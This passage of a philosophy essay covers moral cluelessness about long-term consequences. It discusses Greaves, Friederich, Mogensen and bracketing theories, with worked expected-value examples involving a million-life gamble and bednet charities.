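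Lenman also calls it "a sophistry" to treat an expected value of zero the same way whether it comes from total ignorance or from knowing that an act has no significant effects. An Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as his paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, answers with the example of a magic box. Opening the box will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. You have no more reason to open it than to leave it shut, but you should desperately want to know which it will do. Ignorance therefore greatly affects how we should feel and what we should try to find out, even when it doesn't affect how we should choose.

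### A difference of one millionth

An example with numbers shows how even the odds have to be. Suppose an act saves one life for certain and also leads, much later, to the gain or loss of a million lives. If q is the chance of the gain, the expected number of lives saved is

1 + 1,000,000q − 1,000,000(1 − q) = 1 + 1,000,000(2q − 1).

At even odds the last term is zero and the expected gain is one life. If q is 0.500001, the expected gain rises to three lives. If q is 0.499999, there is an expected loss of one life, and someone who follows expected value should not save the person in front of her. The expected gain is positive only if q is above 0.4999995, so a very small shift in the odds is enough for the distant effects to outweigh the certain life.

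A nearly useless forecast can therefore still matter a great deal, but in a chaotic system a forecaster's advantage over guessing usually shrinks very quickly. Suppose she gives an effect tomorrow a 60% chance of being good rather than bad, and that this ten-point advantage over guessing halves with each further day. After 18 more days, it is so small that an uncertain effect on a million lives counts for less than a certain effect on one. With a billion lives at stake, this would take only ten days longer. Distant effects stop mattering to a decision when foresight fades faster than the stakes grow, as it soon does in a case like this.

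Other effects are almost as easy to foresee in the far future as in the near future. An engineer who buries radioactive waste in leaky drums can't know who will live nearby in 500 years, but she can know that leaking waste is more likely to harm them than help them. Learning a single fact can sometimes make a distant effect relevant to a decision again. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, describes a woman hurrying to catch a boat who comes to a fork in the road and has no idea which way the harbour lies. Given what she knows, either road is equally likely to be the right one, but a signpost would show her which to take.

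In the million-life example, perfect foresight would be worth about half a million lives on average, because the agent could act only when a gain would follow. An AI system that could easily find out whether a gain or a loss would follow would have a strong reason to do so. But if the system claimed only that q was 0.499999, and advised against saving the life, researchers would need records of about a trillion similar cases to distinguish that figure from one half. They could not check the figure against the system's past forecasts, so they would have to trust its model of the world, and a very small error in that model could reverse the advice.

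Even odds are also less reassuring to people who think causing harm is worse than failing to do good. If each life lost counts twice as much as each life gained, the act in the example scores 1 + 500,000 − 1,000,000, or −499,999. MacAskill and Mogensen's paralysis argument uses a similar imbalance. As Friederich summarizes it, people who must avoid causing serious harm but can't predict the distant effects of their actions would have to avoid acting at all. Foresight-based responsibility has the same problem if it counts foreseen harms but not benefits, unless it also requires that the agent's act made those harms more likely.

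### Conflicting reasons

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a more serious problem when it is "complex", meaning that we have some reasons to think one act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better than another's, some reasons to think the reverse, and no clear way to weigh them.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Studies show fairly reliably how many children's deaths the nets prevent. But preventing deaths also affects the size of the population, because the surviving children may have children of their own and parents may have fewer babies when more children survive. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Foreign funding may also make governments less likely to provide health care themselves. Unlike the stories about the old lady, the arguments for and against a larger population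 are not mirror images, so we have no reason to treat them as exactly balanced.

Friederich explains the difference by how much an effect depends on everything else that happens. Flicking a switch turns on a lamp in almost any circumstances. But if helping an old lady delays traffic, and two strangers meet as a result and have a son, Max, countless other things also had to happen exactly as they did for Max to exist. Friederich thinks it arbitrary to pick out the help as *the* cause of Max's existence, and says that holding people responsible for such effects would give them hopelessly many responsibilities.

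The same could be said of the hospital scheduling system, whose choice of date was one of many things that had to happen for a child to be hurt on a new street. But Friederich's argument also relies on people being unable to predict or control such effects. A system that could do both would have less of an excuse, even if the injury had many other causes.

Friederich is also more optimistic than Greaves about charities, because researchers can study effects that occur in a wide range of circumstances. The charity evaluator GiveWell considered whether free nets might make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets, cause unfair treatment within communities, or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. This is good evidence about the next few years but much weaker evidence about the next few centuries.

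Greaves later suggested choosing projects, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, for their long-term effects from the start. Friederich replied that these can backfire too. Cutting stocks of nuclear weapons, for example, might make a first strike more tempting by leaving the other side less able to retaliate.

### Choosing without exact odds

When the evidence conflicts like this, insisting on a single probability may be a mistake. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person would keep a set of probabilities instead. If all anyone can say in the million-life example is that q lies between 0.499 and 0.501, the expected result ranges from a loss of 1,999 lives to a gain of 2,001. The one life that the act certainly saves barely affects this range.

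Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) combines such ranges with the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. The rule then permits both saving the life and not saving it. Mogensen applies it to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which saved a young child's life for about $4,500 by GiveWell's 2018 estimate, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. If the indirect effects are uncertain enough, even a donor who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

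The same reasoning may apply to much more ordinary acts. A commenter on the forum post noted that saving any child also affects farm animals, the economy and the climate, in ways that may be good or bad. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* goes further, arguing that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails.

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues try to recover the common-sense answer by setting aside the consequences we are clueless about. In one version of their theory, as described in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), we ignore everyone for whom it is indeterminate which option is better and add up the effects on everyone else. The child under the bednet clearly benefits, so we should provide the net. A drawback is that if a factory would certainly benefit its owner slightly, and its effects on a million neighbours might be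 very good or very bad, we would decide on the basis of the owner's small benefit alone.

Better forecasting could make some of these choices easier without predicting anyone's life in detail. If research narrowed the range for q to between 0.5004 and 0.5006, the expected gain would be at least 801 lives and the maximality rule would require the act, whereas a range between 0.4994 and 0.4996 would mean the rule forbade it. With a better estimate of how child survival affects birth rates, a charity could learn whether it ought to hand out more nets or fewer, even if it still couldn't predict which children would be born.
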